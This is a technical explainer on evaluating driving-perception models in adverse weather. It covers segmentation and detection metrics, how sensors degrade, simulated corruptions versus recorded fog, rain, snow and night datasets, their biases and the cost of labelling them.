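# Testing driving perception in bad weather: recorded datasets and simulated corruptions

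## How weather tests of driving perception work

A perception system is the software in an automated vehicle that turns readings from cameras, lidar and radar into a description of the road, the traffic and the people nearby. Planning and control software uses that description to steer and brake. Fog, rain, snow and darkness degrade the readings, yet most of the data engineers use to develop perception systems come from clear days. Cityscapes, a widely used collection of street images from 50 cities, deliberately leaves out heavy rain and snow because Cordts, Enzweiler and colleagues thought such weather needed its own datasets (*The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding*, 2016).

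A tester can get bad-weather data from recorded datasets or simulated corruptions. A recorded dataset holds labeled sensor data that a vehicle captured in real fog, rain, snow or darkness, but such data are scarce and expensive. A simulated corruption is a software change to clear-weather data that imitates weather or a sensor fault. Simulated corruptions are cheap and adjustable, though they may not reproduce the effects of real weather accurately.

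### Tasks and scores

Most weather tests evaluate either semantic segmentation or object detection. In semantic segmentation, the model assigns every pixel of an image a class from a fixed list. Cityscapes scores 19 classes, including road, car, person and traffic sign. In object detection, the model draws a box around each object and names its class. A 2D detector draws rectangles on the camera image, while a 3D detector uses cameras, lidar or both to place boxes in space, each with a position, size and heading. For either task, the tester compares the output with ground truth, the labels treated as correct.

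The usual segmentation score is mean intersection over union (mIoU). For each class, the tester counts over the whole test set the pixels the model labelled correctly (true positives, TP), the pixels it wrongly assigned to the class (false positives, FP) and the pixels of the class it missed (false negatives, FN). The class's score is TP / (TP + FP + FN), and mIoU is the average over classes. Suppose an image has 100 pixels, 90 of road and 10 of a person, and the model gets all the road right but labels half of the person as road. The person scores 5 / (5 + 0 + 5) = 0.50 and the road scores 90 / (90 + 5 + 0) = 0.95. The mIoU is about 0.72, although 95 of the 100 pixels are correct.

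Averaging scores over classes keeps the many road pixels from outweighing the few that show people. Within a class, though, large objects still dominate. One pedestrian close to the camera can outweigh several distant ones, which fog hides first. Pixels that annotators leave unlabelled do not count towards the score, and in bad weather these are often the pixels that the weather has degraded. For *ACDC*, a recorded dataset of fog, rain, snow and night driving, Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2021) let annotators consult a clear photograph of the same place so that they could label many of these regions.

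For detection the usual score is average precision (AP). A detector attaches a confidence to every box. Precision is the share of its boxes that match a real object, and recall is the share of real objects that it finds. Accepting boxes of lower confidence raises recall and usually costs precision; AP is the area under the resulting curve. Take four real cars and a detector that outputs five boxes, the most confident first:

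| Box | Matches a car? | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 2 | yes | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 3 | no | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 4 | yes | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 5 | no | 0.60 | 0.75 |

Each car found adds a strip 0.25 wide and as high as the precision at that point, so AP = 0.25 × (1.00 + 1.00 + 0.75) = 0.69. The detector never finds the fourth car, which adds nothing. (Benchmarks differ a little in how they smooth and trim the curve.)

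Benchmarks differ in what counts as a match. *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (2023) explains that KITTI, an early driving dataset, requires a predicted box to overlap the true one by 70 percent. The dataset paper *nuScenes* (2019) replaced overlap with the distance between the two centres on the ground, and its protocol averages AP over limits of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 metres. *Auto-Labelling-Based Domain Transfer for 3D Object Detection on a Bicycle-Mounted LiDAR Platform* (2026) follows that protocol because overlap is unstable when the lidar returns only a few points per object. If the predicted box for a 4.5-metre car is the right size but 1.5 metres too far down the road, it overlaps the true box by 50 percent, so it is not a match under KITTI's rule. Under the nuScenes rule, it is a match at the 2 and 4 metre limits but not at 0.5 or 1. The measured effect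 of fog on the same detector can therefore depend on the benchmark.

AP also summarises performance across every possible confidence threshold, while a vehicle on the road uses only one, so it is not an error rate. The bicycle-lidar paper therefore adds counts of hits, false alarms and misses at a fixed setting (confidence of at least 0.3, centres within 2 metres). For pedestrians and cyclists, it treats recall as more important because a miss is worse than a false alarm.

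### What weather does to each sensor

A camera collects whatever light reaches it. A lidar sends out laser pulses and times their echoes to produce a cloud of points. Radar uses radio waves, and *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) describes it as largely immune to poor light and highly resilient to weather. Darkness is mainly a problem for the camera, because lidar supplies its own light.

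Sezgin, Vriesman and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Autonomous Driving in Adverse Weather*, set up all three sensors side by side in an indoor test hall and drove a white compact SUV towards them from 20 metres away. They repeated the run in dry air, in rain of 16 and 98 millimetres per hour, and in fog with a visibility of about 8 metres, both under daytime lighting and in the dark. Visibility, also called meteorological optical range, is the distance at which fog reduces contrast to 5 percent. It equals ln 20 divided by the attenuation coefficient, which is the rate per metre at which the fog weakens light. *First-principles Based 3D Virtual Simulation Testing for Discovering SOTIF Corner Cases* (2024) uses this relation to set fog density. A visibility of 50 metres corresponds to a coefficient of about 0.06 per metre, and the fog in the hall was about six times denser than that.

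Fog reduces colour, edges and contrast in camera images, and the effect grows with distance. When Sezgin and colleagues ran an image detector on their recordings, its confidence in detecting the approaching car was much lower in fog and recovered only when the car was close. Detection was worse in darkness, when the car was lit only by its own lamps. The detector often missed it altogether, although nearly half of the detector's training images showed night scenes. The night images were also the blurriest, which the team attributes partly to longer exposure, and low light adds noise. Contrast over the whole image was highest in daytime fog, because the fog at that site spread out the brightness values, so a simple image statistic can improve while detection gets worse.

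Rain and snow also put water on the glass in front of the sensors. For *MUSES*, a recorded dataset with camera, lidar and radar, Brödermann, Bruggemann and colleagues (2024) coated the sensor windows with a water repellent and wiped them regularly. Their images probably show fewer drops than images from an unattended car would. The radar dataset *RADIATE* (2020) reports that heavy snowfall can block the sensors within three minutes. Snow also changes the scene. On ACDC, segmentation of road and sidewalk is worst in snow, probably because the two look alike under a white cover.

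Fog and rain weaken the lidar pulse, which has to cross them twice, and droplets near the car reflect part of it back, creating false points in empty air. In the test hall, the lidar returned about 14,000 points from the ground in dry conditions, 8,000 in rain and 2,000 in fog. Part of the loss in rain came from puddles, which deflect the beam. Bijelic, Gruber and Ritter (2019), in *A Benchmark for Lidar Sensors in Fog*, tested four lidars in a fog chamber and found a cloud of false points around the sensor. With visibility below 40 metres, the lidars could detect even a target of 90 percent reflectivity only to well under 25 metres, which is too short for an emergency stop. Real objects may be harder to detect, because the targets had become wet and shiny in the chamber. A detector that uses such a point cloud misses some objects and reports others that do not exist.

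Radar was the most reliable sensor, detecting the SUV in every condition. It returned the fewest points from the SUV in heavy rain, perhaps because water had collected on its cover. It also detected the raindrops themselves, out to about 5 metres in light rain and 11 in heavy rain. Possenti and colleagues add that dirt on the cover weakens the signal and that reflective surroundings produce ghost targets, which are indirect echoes that look like objects.

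### One clear scene, treated both ways

To record a street in real fog, a tester must wait for fog, drive the route and pay people to label the images. Simulated fog can instead be added to a labelled photograph taken on a clear day. The tester chooses a visibility, and software estimates how far away the scene is at each pixel and fades the pixel accordingly. In *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection*, Mohamed and Huang (2026) built a pipeline that fades images this way and uses the same visibility setting to weaken the lidar points and add false ones.

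The recorded and simulated foggy pictures differ in more than the fog. In the recorded one, the parked cars and the camera's exposure have changed, and the road may be wet. Mohamed and Huang point out that fog also tends to empty the streets, so fewer people appear. In the simulated one, every car and pedestrian is in the same place as before and the original labels still apply, so a tester can attribute any change in the score to the simulated fog. However, the test misses any effect the software doesn't simulate, such as drops on the lens.

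A fog chamber allows a stricter comparison of real and simulated images, because both can show the same objects under the same lighting and fog density. *SynFog* (2024) filled a chamber with artificial mist, measured the mist's density with a laser and built a virtual copy of the chamber. As the mist thickened, the paper's detailed simulation of the camera and the light followed the changes in each colour channel of the real images, but the standard atmospheric scattering model did not.

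Simulation also lets the tester set the strength of the weather, usually on a severity scale from 1 to 5. The scale comes from *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019), which applied 15 corruptions at five severities to ordinary photographs. The corruptions include snow, frost and fog, as well as noise, blur and digital artefacts. *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues, 2019) applied the same corruptions to Cityscapes and called the result Cityscapes-C. A fixed set like this is called a corruption benchmark, and its headline score is typically an average over all corruptions and severities.

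These severity numbers have no physical unit. Fog at severity 3 doesn't correspond to a stated visibility, and it may be easier or harder for a model than snow at severity 3. Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) used only severity 3 in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* because they considered 1 too weak and 5 too strong. If a simulation follows the physics of fog, testers can specify visibility in metres instead. *Context-aware Bayesian Fusion for Multimodal Object Detection* (2026) uses simulated fog with visibility of 75, 50 and 30 metres to find the point at which detection begins to fail. Recorded datasets rarely state the visibility, so they seldom allow this kind of test.

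To measure how much worse a model performs in bad weather, a tester also needs its score in good weather. With simulated corruptions, that is the score on the unaltered data. The comparison is harder with recorded data. The segmentation network HRNet scores 80.4 percent mIoU on Cityscapes but 35.3 percent on ACDC when trained only on Cityscapes. Weather and darkness account for some of the 45-point gap, but ACDC also shows Swiss roads filmed with a GoPro, while Cityscapes shows mostly German city streets filmed with an automotive stereo camera.

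Clear daytime data from the same route, and ideally from the same sensors, helps to separate these causes. For ACDC, Sakaridis and colleagues drove each route again in clear daylight and matched the images by GPS. Brödermann and colleagues also repeated their routes. Even then the match is imperfect. The ACDC camera was in front of the windscreen in clear weather and at night, but behind it in fog, rain and snow. The 2021 release of ACDC has labels only for the bad-weather images, so a tester who wants a clear-weather score has to label the clear-weather images first.

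### What a tester has to find out

Any weather test, of either kind, leaves a tester with three questions.

The name of a condition doesn't reliably indicate what weather a test covered. Michaelis and colleagues note that images marked "rainy" in BDD100K, a large driving dataset, often show only wet roads.

Annotators spent an average of 3.3 hours labeling each ACDC image, while images with simulated fog have the same labels as the clear originals.

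A result from one sensor or place may not hold for another. When Bijelic and colleagues tested lidars in the fog chamber at a visibility of 36 metres, both Ibeo lidars detected every target in the scene, but the two Velodyne lidars still had difficulty with the more distant ones.

### Ranking models and estimating an error rate

Whether simulated corruptions can stand in for recorded bad weather depends on the purpose of the test. A developer choosing between models needs to know which one performs best in fog. A safety engineer needs the error rate of one model, such as the share of pedestrians it will miss in fog at the threshold the vehicle uses. Simulated fog may be adequate for the developer but not for the engineer. Suppose three models score 30, 40 and 50 on simulated fog and 50, 55 and 60 on recorded fog. The simulated scores correlate perfectly with the recorded ones and rank the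 models correctly, but they are 10 to 20 points too low.

Agnihotri and colleagues compared many segmentation models' scores on ACDC with their average scores on the 15 corruptions. They found a correlation of 0.76 and concluded that corruptions are a reliable proxy "for relative analysis". A correlation across models doesn't show how far off any one model's score is, and at 0.76, models can still rank differently on the two tests.

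Michaelis and colleagues supply a case of both problems. They trained the same type of detector on standard images, on images repainted in the style of artworks, and on the two sets together, and measured AP (in percent):

| Training images | Cityscapes-C (simulated) | BDD100K, real snow | BDD100K, real night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 12.2 | 23.6 | 21.5 |
| Repainted only | 14.7 | 18.7 | 16.8 |
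| Both | 17.2 | 24.2 | 22.5 |

Training on both standard and repainted images gives the highest score in every column, so a developer choosing by the simulated score would have picked the best option. But training on repainted images alone beats training on standard images alone on the simulated corruptions, and does clearly worse in real snow and at night. The simulated result is even less reliable for predicting the size of the loss. The standard detector keeps 33 percent of its clean score on Cityscapes-C, against 85 percent in real snow and 72 percent at night. Part of that difference arises because BDD100K has other streets, other cameras and often mild weather, while the Cityscapes-C average includes blur, noise and the highest severities. An engineer who had only the 33 percent figure could not have known how much to correct it.

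Model rankings on recorded data can also change with the conditions. Among models trained on Cityscapes and tested on ACDC, DeepLabv3+ scores 12 points of mIoU higher than its predecessor DeepLabv2 in fog (45.7 against 33.5) but 5 points lower at night (25.0 against 30.1).

An error rate depends on how often each condition occurs. Hendrycks and Dietterich define robustness as average accuracy over corruptions, ideally weighted by their real-world frequencies, but their benchmark gives all five severities the same weight. ACDC doesn't reflect real-world frequencies either, because Sakaridis and colleagues kept only stretches with intense weather and chose images for their complexity and variety. A score on its fog images therefore describes performance in thick fog and difficult scenes. To estimate the miss rate over a winter of driving, an engineer also needs to know how often the vehicle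 will meet fog of each density.

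## What the recorded fog, rain, snow and night datasets cover

*Seeing Through Fog Without Seeing Fog* (Bijelic, Gruber and colleagues, 2019) cites an estimate that thick fog makes up about 0.01 percent of driving in North America. Even in foggy regions, visibility falls below 50 metres no more than about 15 times a year. At the North American rate, a car would have to drive 10,000 hours to record one hour of thick fog. Testers therefore depend on the few teams that have gone out looking for bad weather.

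### From 23 foggy images to several thousand

*BDD100K* gives a rough idea of how often fog, rain, snow and night appear in footage of ordinary driving. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2018) gathered 100,000 videos of 40 seconds each from tens of thousands of drivers in the United States. Annotators then labelled every pixel of one image from each of 10,000 randomly sampled videos. Sakaridis and colleagues, who made the ACDC dataset, counted 23 of those images with fog, 213 with rain, 765 with snow and 345 taken at night.

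We would expect about this little fog in a random sample. The night count is harder to explain, because Yu and colleagues describe the videos as split about equally between day and night, so a random sample should contain about 5,000 night images. The pixel-labelled images don't have the same mix of conditions as the videos, so the variety of the full collection can't be used to judge how varied they are.

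Many of the night labels are also unusable. *Guided Curriculum Model Adaptation and Uncertainty-Aware Evaluation for Semantic Nighttime Image Segmentation* (2019), which introduced the night dataset Dark Zurich, reports severe labelling errors in about 70 percent of the 345 night images, especially in dark regions. That leaves around 100 usable images.

The first datasets made for bad conditions were small. Foggy Driving, from *Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data* (2017), has 101 labelled images of real fog. Dark Zurich has 2,416 night images from a camera mounted on a car in Zurich, but only a few are labelled. The 2019 version has 151 labelled night images, all from one lap reserved for testing. *Map-Guided Curriculum Domain Adaptation and Uncertainty-Aware Evaluation for Semantic Nighttime Image Segmentation* (2020) added 50 more for validation, which is why both 151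 and 201 appear in the literature.

Bijelic and colleagues drove 10,000 kilometres through Germany, Sweden, Denmark and Finland to record Seeing Through Fog. Their car carried a stereo camera, two lidars, a radar, a thermal camera and a gated camera, which sends out flashes of light and records only the reflections from a chosen range of distances. They labelled one frame in every hundred, which gave 5,500 in clear weather, 1,000 in light fog, 1,000 in dense fog and 4,000 in rain or snow. The *Canadian Adverse Driving Conditions Dataset* (CADC; Pitropov, Garcia and colleagues, 2020) provides 3D boxes for 7,000 frames of winter driving around Waterloo, Ontario.

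Unusually, the 1,414 training images and 508 validation images in Ulm University's *ADUULM-Dataset* (2020) all show good weather, while its 1,559 test images show conditions such as darkness, fog and heavy rain. A tester can therefore train a model on good weather and test it on bad weather with data from the same car and area. But the university doesn't break down the test images by condition, so a tester who wants a score for fog alone has to sort them first.

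ACDC (2021) has 1,000 labelled images each for fog, rain and snow, and 1,006 for night. That is ten times as many foggy images as Foggy Driving and more than forty times as many as BDD100K. Because each condition has the same classes and about the same number of images, a tester can compare a model's fog score with its snow score without either score depending on only a few images. Sakaridis and colleagues have since labelled 1,503 of the matching clear-weather images, so testers no longer have to label them themselves to get a clear-weather score.

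*IDD-AW* (Shaik, Malreddy and colleagues, 2023) follows a similar plan in India, with 1,500 images in rain, 1,500 in fog, 1,000 in snow and 1,000 in low light. The camera takes a colour and a near-infrared image at the same time. Traffic is much denser than in ACDC. Over 300 images show more than 20 vehicles, people or animals, while ACDC has only 10 to 20 such images.

ACDC and IDD-AW both treat night as a fourth kind of weather, so neither has a category for fog at night, but MUSES does. Brödermann and colleagues recorded 500 of its 2,500 samples on clear days, 1,000 by day in fog, rain or snow, and 1,000 at night. The night samples include 250 each in clear weather, fog, rain and snow. Because MUSES covers all eight combinations of weather and light, a tester can check whether darkness lowers a model's performance more in fog than in clear air.

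The newest datasets are more specialised. Gohari, Mehr and Eskandarian (2026), in *Real-World Perception for Autonomous Driving in Adverse Weather*, labelled 750 images from a research car called X-CAR, 30 for each of 25 combinations of route and condition. *Fog-FWL* (2026) has 7,527 frames from a full-waveform lidar, which keeps the whole returning signal so that software can search it for objects hidden by fog, in this case nearby vehicles in artificial fog. A public dataset from 2025 contains images and point clouds recorded in dry, rainy and foggy conditions in the indoor hall where Sezgin and colleagues had tested their sensors.

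The table gives the labelled samples for each condition. A dash means that the dataset has no such category.

| Dataset | Place | Sensors | Labels | Fog | Rain | Snow | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foggy Driving (2017) | Zurich and web images | camera | pixels, boxes | 101 | – | – | – |
| BDD100K (2018), pixel labels only | United States | camera | pixels | 23 | 213 | 765 | 345 |
| Dark Zurich (2019, 2020) | Zurich | camera | pixels | – | – | – | 201 |
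| Seeing Through Fog (2019) | northern Europe | cameras, lidar, radar | 2D and 3D boxes | 2,000 | 4,000 together with snow | see rain | included, no count |
| CADC (2020) | Waterloo, Ontario | 8 cameras, lidar | 3D boxes | – | – | 7,000, varying snowfall | – |
| ADUULM (2020) | Ulm area | cameras, lidar | pixels, lidar points | 1,559 for all conditions | see fog | see fog | see fog |
| ACDC (2021) | Switzerland | camera | pixels | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,006 |
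| IDD-AW (2023) | India | colour and near-infrared camera | pixels | 1,500 | 1,500 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| MUSES (2024) | Switzerland | cameras, lidar, radar | pixels | 583 | 584 | 583 | 1,000, of which 750 also count as fog, rain or snow |
| X-CAR set (2026) | campus, highway, residential and rural routes | 5 cameras | 2D boxes | 120 | 120 | 120 | 120 in low light, 120 in no light |
| Fog-FWL (2026) | artificial fog | full-waveform lidar | 3D boxes | 7,527 | – | – | – |

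Errors enter counts like these as papers repeat them. Shaik and colleagues, for instance, swap two BDD100K counts, listing 345 snow images and 765 night images. The Dark Zurich papers give 345 as the number of night images, so the swap more than doubles the apparent number. A harmless discrepancy appears in ADUULM, whose three parts add up to 3,481 images, one fewer than the total on the university's page.

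A dataset can also have many frames but little variety in weather. Pitropov and colleagues recorded the 7,000 CADC frames on three days, in 75 sequences of 15 to 30 seconds. The sequences cover about 20 kilometres, so there is a labelled frame roughly every 3 metres, and the same parked car may appear in dozens of them. Seeing Through Fog has only one labelled frame for every ten seconds of recording, so its 1,000 frames of dense fog probably contain more variety than 1,000 CADC frames. A tester who treats every CADC frame as an independent trial will be far too confident in the score.

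IDD-AW lies in between. Shaik and colleagues took its 5,000 images from 202 driving sequences, keeping only frames at least three seconds apart. They put each whole sequence in either the training set or the test set, with about a fifth in the test set. That leaves about 40 test sequences for four conditions, so a single unusual stretch of road can noticeably change the score for snow or fog.

### How selection shapes the data

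Sakaridis and colleagues limited ACDC to recordings with one adverse condition at a time and kept only the stretches where that condition was intense. This gives clean categories but leaves out much of what a driver would call bad weather, such as thin mist, drizzle or rain after dark. A model could do well in every ACDC category and still have trouble on a wet road at night, where light from headlamps mixes with reflections.

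Shaik and colleagues also recorded only one condition per capture. They then shortlisted "visually appealing frames" that showed a variety of traffic and the bad weather. A frame badly blurred by rain isn't visually appealing, so this step may have removed some of the images on which a model would do worst.

Seeing Through Fog includes frames with mixed weather, but they are hard to find because annotators labelled fog with rain or snow as either rain or snow, depending on the state of the road. The fog score therefore covers only fog without precipitation. Bijelic and colleagues also merged the rain and snow classes for their experiments, so anyone testing on snow alone has to separate the 4,000 merged frames again.

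Because the MUSES team coated and wiped its sensor windows, the dataset probably has few badly blocked views. K-Radar, a detection dataset with camera, lidar and radar, has many. Its 58 sequences have the usual weather labels, but *RAF* (2026) points out that these labels don't capture how badly the weather degraded the camera image. The paper regroups the sequences by how much of the camera's view was blocked. The view is clear in 21 and partly blocked in 28. In the other 9, snow, rain or fog covers the entire image and no objects are visible. Testers can use those nine sequences to study what happens when the camera fails, because they include ground truth for the hidden objects.

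The 583 foggy images in MUSES contain about 1,200 labelled road users, while the 584 rainy ones contain about 7,100. That is an average of 2.06 per image in fog and 12.13 in rain, compared with 9.56 in clear weather. Brödermann and colleagues explain that annotators find it harder to tell individual objects apart in fog, and that heavy fog occurs mostly in rural areas, where there is less traffic. A fog score for pedestrians or cyclists is therefore based on far fewer examples than a reader would expect from the number of images.

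Labelled objects tend to be the easier ones. In MUSES, the average distance to a labelled road user is 38 metres in fog and 47 in clear weather. (These distances come from the lidar, which returned nothing from 22 percent of the labelled objects in fog, so the comparison is rough.) Pedestrians completely hidden by fog have no labels, so a model loses no points for missing them. For X-CAR, Gohari and colleagues labelled only objects they could identify, left out those smaller than 20 by 20 pixels when scoring, and chose images with at least one object where possible. Each choice is reasonable, but the first two remove the faint and distant objects that fog affects most.

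### A coverage grid

Suppose a tester wants a separate result for every combination of factors likely to matter. Seven weather conditions (clear, plus light and heavy fog, rain and snow), each by day and at night, make 14 combinations. Testing these on city streets, country roads and motorways raises the total to 42, and covering three regions, say central Europe, North America and India, raises it to 126.

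The MUSES test set has 750 images, or about six per cell. But all of them come from Switzerland, so two-thirds of the cells are empty from the start. The test set has the same mix of conditions as the whole dataset. If its images were spread evenly over road types and intensities, the other 42 cells would fill up like this:

| Condition | Test images | Cells | Images per cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 150 | 3 | 50 |
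| Fog, rain or snow by day, each | 100 | 6 | 17 |
| Clear night | 75 | 3 | 25 |
| Fog, rain or snow at night, each | 75 | 6 | 12 or 13 |

At two road users per foggy image, the cell for heavy fog at night on a country road contains about 26 road users of all kinds. If a model misses five, its miss rate is 19 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 9 to 38 percent. Even that interval is optimistic, because it treats the 26 as independent, and several may come from the same drive. The images are also spread unevenly across the cells. Heavy fog is mostly rural, so the cells for heavy fog in the city may be nearly empty.

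ACDC, IDD-AW and MUSES together have too few foggy images to fill the grid. Measuring a miss rate of 20 percent to within 5 percentage points takes about 250 objects, or about 120 foggy images at the average number of objects per image in MUSES. The full grid has 36 fog cells, so it needs about 4,300 foggy images. The three datasets have 3,083, including those meant for training, and none are from North America.

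Gohari and colleagues set their grid before labelling. They crossed four routes (campus, highway, residential and rural) with six conditions (fog, rain, snow, direct sunlight, low light and no light), and added one set in good light on the campus route. The recordings were very uneven. Of the 156,345 images they chose from, 58,075 came from the campus and only 15,155 from the highway. They removed this imbalance by selecting 30 images for each cell. Their total is also 750 images, but with 25 cells instead of 126, every cell contains images.

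Their results show why the grid should include road type. In fog, the widely used detector YOLOv8 has an AP of 17 percent on the highway and 53 percent on the rural route, a threefold difference that a single fog score would hide. Both figures are uncertain because each comes from only thirty images, and the routes differ in traffic as well as in visibility.

The small grid doesn't cross weather with light. Both are in a single list of six conditions, so there is no cell for fog at night, and no condition is divided by severity. Each cell has 30 images, but only six from each of five cameras pointing in different directions. People make up 17.7 percent of the 3,169 labelled objects, an average of about 22 per cell. A tester can use this set to find out which combinations deserve a closer look, but not to estimate how many pedestrians a detector will miss in any one of them.

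### How far the datasets record intensity

Intensity is the hardest part of the grid to fill, because most of the datasets don't record it. *FogDrive* (Panwar, Varshney and Patil, 2026) lists the fog in Foggy Driving, Seeing Through Fog and ACDC as uncalibrated, meaning that the images come with no measured density. Panwar and colleagues complain that real fog arrives "at severities recorded rather than chosen", though most of the datasets in the table don't record severity either.

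Seeing Through Fog comes closest among the road recordings. Annotators judged by eye whether visibility had fallen below 1 kilometre (light fog) or below 100 metres (dense fog). The light class is therefore very wide. By the relation between visibility and attenuation, a car 100 metres away keeps about 74 percent of its contrast when visibility is 1 kilometre, but 5 percent when visibility is 100 metres. A car at that distance can therefore be plain to see or almost invisible in frames labelled as light fog.

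Measuring fog from a moving car is difficult. The weather station on Bijelic and colleagues' vehicle recorded temperature, wind speed and humidity, but not visibility. They found that extreme weather occurs only locally and changes very quickly, so even a good instrument on the roof would measure the air around the car better than the air between the camera and a pedestrian 80 metres ahead.

*Seeing Through Fog* also has 1,500 labelled frames from a fog chamber with measured fog densities. They cover visibilities of 30, 40 and 50 metres under day and night lighting, with about 250 frames for each of the six combinations. *Fog-FWL* grades its artificial fog too, with difficulty levels based on attenuation. Both kinds of artificial fog give the tester a known density, but without real streets and traffic. Visibility in the chamber frames stops at 50 metres, and most fog that drivers meet is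 thinner than that, which leaves a gap between these frames and the road recordings in *Seeing Through Fog*.

Snow has no standard scale either. CADC includes varying levels of snowfall, but as *LIORNet* (2026) notes, its annotators did not label the lidar points that come from snowflakes. WADS, another winter dataset, has separate classes for falling snow and snow on the ground, so a tester could count the snowflake points in each scan as a rough measure of intensity. *LIORNet* grades the snow in its own recordings from Inje in South Korea, Luleå in Sweden and Copenhagen by whether there was an official heavy snowfall warning, a milder snowfall advisory or no alert. Alerts are easy to record and work for any sensor, but each one covers a whole district for hours, during which the snow in front of the car may thicken or stop.

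Another option is to grade how bad the picture looks, whatever the weather was. Zendel, Schörghuber and colleagues did this in *Unifying Panoptic Segmentation for Autonomous Driving* for WildDash2, a set of 5,032 scenes from public dashcam videos from around the world. They graded each scene as none, low or high for ten visual hazards, including blur, overexposure, a dirty or reflecting windscreen, and visible particles of fog, rain or snow. Although they searched for difficult scenes, only 4.4 percent have a low level of particles and 1.9 percent a high level (roughly 220 and 95 images). Part of the reason is that rain is often invisible in a still image, or shows up only as water on the windscreen. The grades also have no physical unit, so a "high" in WildDash2 can't be matched to a visibility in metres or to a severity in a corruption benchmark.

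WildDash2 is more useful for glare, which most weather datasets leave out. About 410 of its images, or 8.2 percent, are highly overexposed. X-CAR adds 120 images in direct sunlight. Testers have to use older collections for some other hazards. The survey *Perception and Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles Under Adverse Weather Conditions* (2021) describes a library of sample views from the cameras of public safety vehicles on patrol and at disasters. The library includes driving into the sun, ice on the glass, dirty windscreens and moving wipers.

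None of the datasets in the table has a separate category for spray, icy roads or flooding. Spray from other vehicles requires a wet road and fast traffic, and X-CAR has fewer recordings of its highway route than of any other. Some of the 4,000 rain and snow frames in Seeing Through Fog may well show spray or ice, but a tester would have to sort them by hand. The car's road friction sensor could help to find the slippery stretches. Flooding is rarer still, and recording teams have good reason to avoid flooded roads.

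## What it costs to record and label bad-weather data

Recording teams rarely publish a budget, but several report how far they drove and how long they spent on labels. Producing a labeled bad-weather image involves waiting for the weather, driving in it, repeating the route on a clear day, calibrating the sensors, drawing the labels and checking them. When every pixel needs a label, drawing and checking the labels probably takes more working time than all the other steps combined.

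### Waiting and driving

Bijelic and colleagues drove 10,000 kilometres to record Seeing Through Fog and got an average of one labelled frame of dense fog per 10 kilometres. They got one frame of fog, light or dense, per 5 kilometres and one of rain or snow per 2.5 kilometres.

At one labelled frame for every ten seconds of recording, the 1,000 frames of dense fog correspond to just under three hours. At the rate dense fog occurs in North America, finding that much would have taken about 28,000 hours of driving. The team needed far fewer hours because it drove through northern Europe in February and December.

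The time spent waiting for bad weather is harder to estimate, because Bijelic and colleagues describe the campaign as two drives of two weeks each but elsewhere give its length as two months or three months. If a crew of two works 40 hours a week, four weeks take 320 working hours, or 19 minutes per frame of dense fog, and three months take about an hour per frame. Even the higher figure is less than a third of the 3.3 hours that annotators spent on an average ACDC image. But a team can hire more annotators to finish labeling sooner, whereas it may have to wait until the next winter if it misses the fog in December.

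Much of what a car records is also unusable. For the X-CAR set, Gohari and colleagues started with almost seven hours of recording from five cameras, about 1.2 million images. They removed the 30 percent recorded while the car was driving to or from the route. Then they kept two frames per second from each camera instead of ten, since images a tenth of a second apart are nearly identical. That left 156,345 images, of which they labelled 750 by hand.

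### The second drive and the calibration

ACDC and MUSES repeat each route in clear daylight, which roughly doubles the driving but doesn't require rare weather. Repeating the routes can still mean needing the car and its sensors for months. The MUSES recordings ran from November 2022 to July 2023.

Someone then has to pair each bad-weather image with a clear one. Choosing the clear image with the nearest GPS position can fail where a route passes the same spot twice, because that image may face the other way. The ACDC team's software minimizes the total distance between paired images while keeping them in order, so if image B comes after image A in the foggy recording, B's clear partner can't come before A's.

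A car with several sensors also needs calibration, so that a lidar point lands on the right pixel. Brödermann and colleagues used a precision checkerboard to measure the optics of their two cameras, one of them an event camera, which registers changes in brightness at each pixel. They worked out the relative positions of the two cameras and the lidar one pair at a time, then adjusted the three results until they were consistent. For the radar, they calculated the rotation by matching scans and measured the offset. If the lidar's angle is off by half a degree, a point 50 metres away shifts sideways by 44 centimetres, about the width of a pedestrian.

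Readings from different sensors also have to be matched in time. The MUSES radar completes four scans a second, so a camera image can be taken up to an eighth of a second before or after the nearest scan. A car moving at 50 kilometres an hour travels 1.7 metres in that time. The team synchronised the clocks and chose camera images taken as close in time as possible to a lidar and a radar reading.

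Protecting privacy adds more manual work. Brödermann and colleagues drew boxes around all recognisable faces and number plates, blurred them with the help of tracking software, and checked every image. They don't report how long this or calibration took, so the labelling times below understate the total work.

### Labelling in two stages

Bad-weather images take long to label because annotators often can't tell what they are looking at. The ACDC and MUSES teams therefore split the work into a draft and a revision:

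1. **Draft.** The annotator sees only the bad-weather image, outlines whatever is recognisable and leaves the rest without a class.
2. **Revision.** The annotator now also sees the clear image of the same place and the video from around the moment of the picture. For MUSES, there is also an enhanced version of the image, along with lidar and event-camera data. The annotator fills in blank regions and corrects mistakes.
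3. **Comparison.** Pixels with the same class in both versions count as clear. Pixels that were blank in the draft, or whose class changed, count as uncertain, even if they now have a reliable label.

If a raindrop on the glass hides part of a kerb, the annotator leaves that patch blank in the draft. An image of the same place, taken in clear weather on another day, shows a sidewalk there, so in the revision the annotator labels the patch "sidewalk" and marks it as uncertain. The clear image helps less with a moving car, which probably wasn't there that day, so the annotator needs the video or the other sensors to label it.

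MUSES has a further kind of uncertainty, in which a pixel's class is certain but the object it belongs to is not. For example, where two parked cars blur together, an annotator may be sure that a pixel belongs to a car but not sure which one.

In ACDC, about 85 percent of pixels have a label and count as clear, 7.5 percent have a label but count as uncertain, and 7.5 percent have no label. Annotators had 20 minutes to revise the draft labels, not counting quality control, so the team told them to start with road users and with distant or unclear objects. The same step took MUSES annotators 45 minutes to almost two hours. Their revision raised the share of labelled pixels from roughly 70 percent to 78.5 percent and the number of labelled objects by half.

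### Hours per image

The 4,006 bad-weather images in ACDC took 3.3 hours each to label, or about 13,200 hours in total. That is nearly eight years of work for one person at 1,700 hours a year. The smaller MUSES dataset took 11,827 hours.

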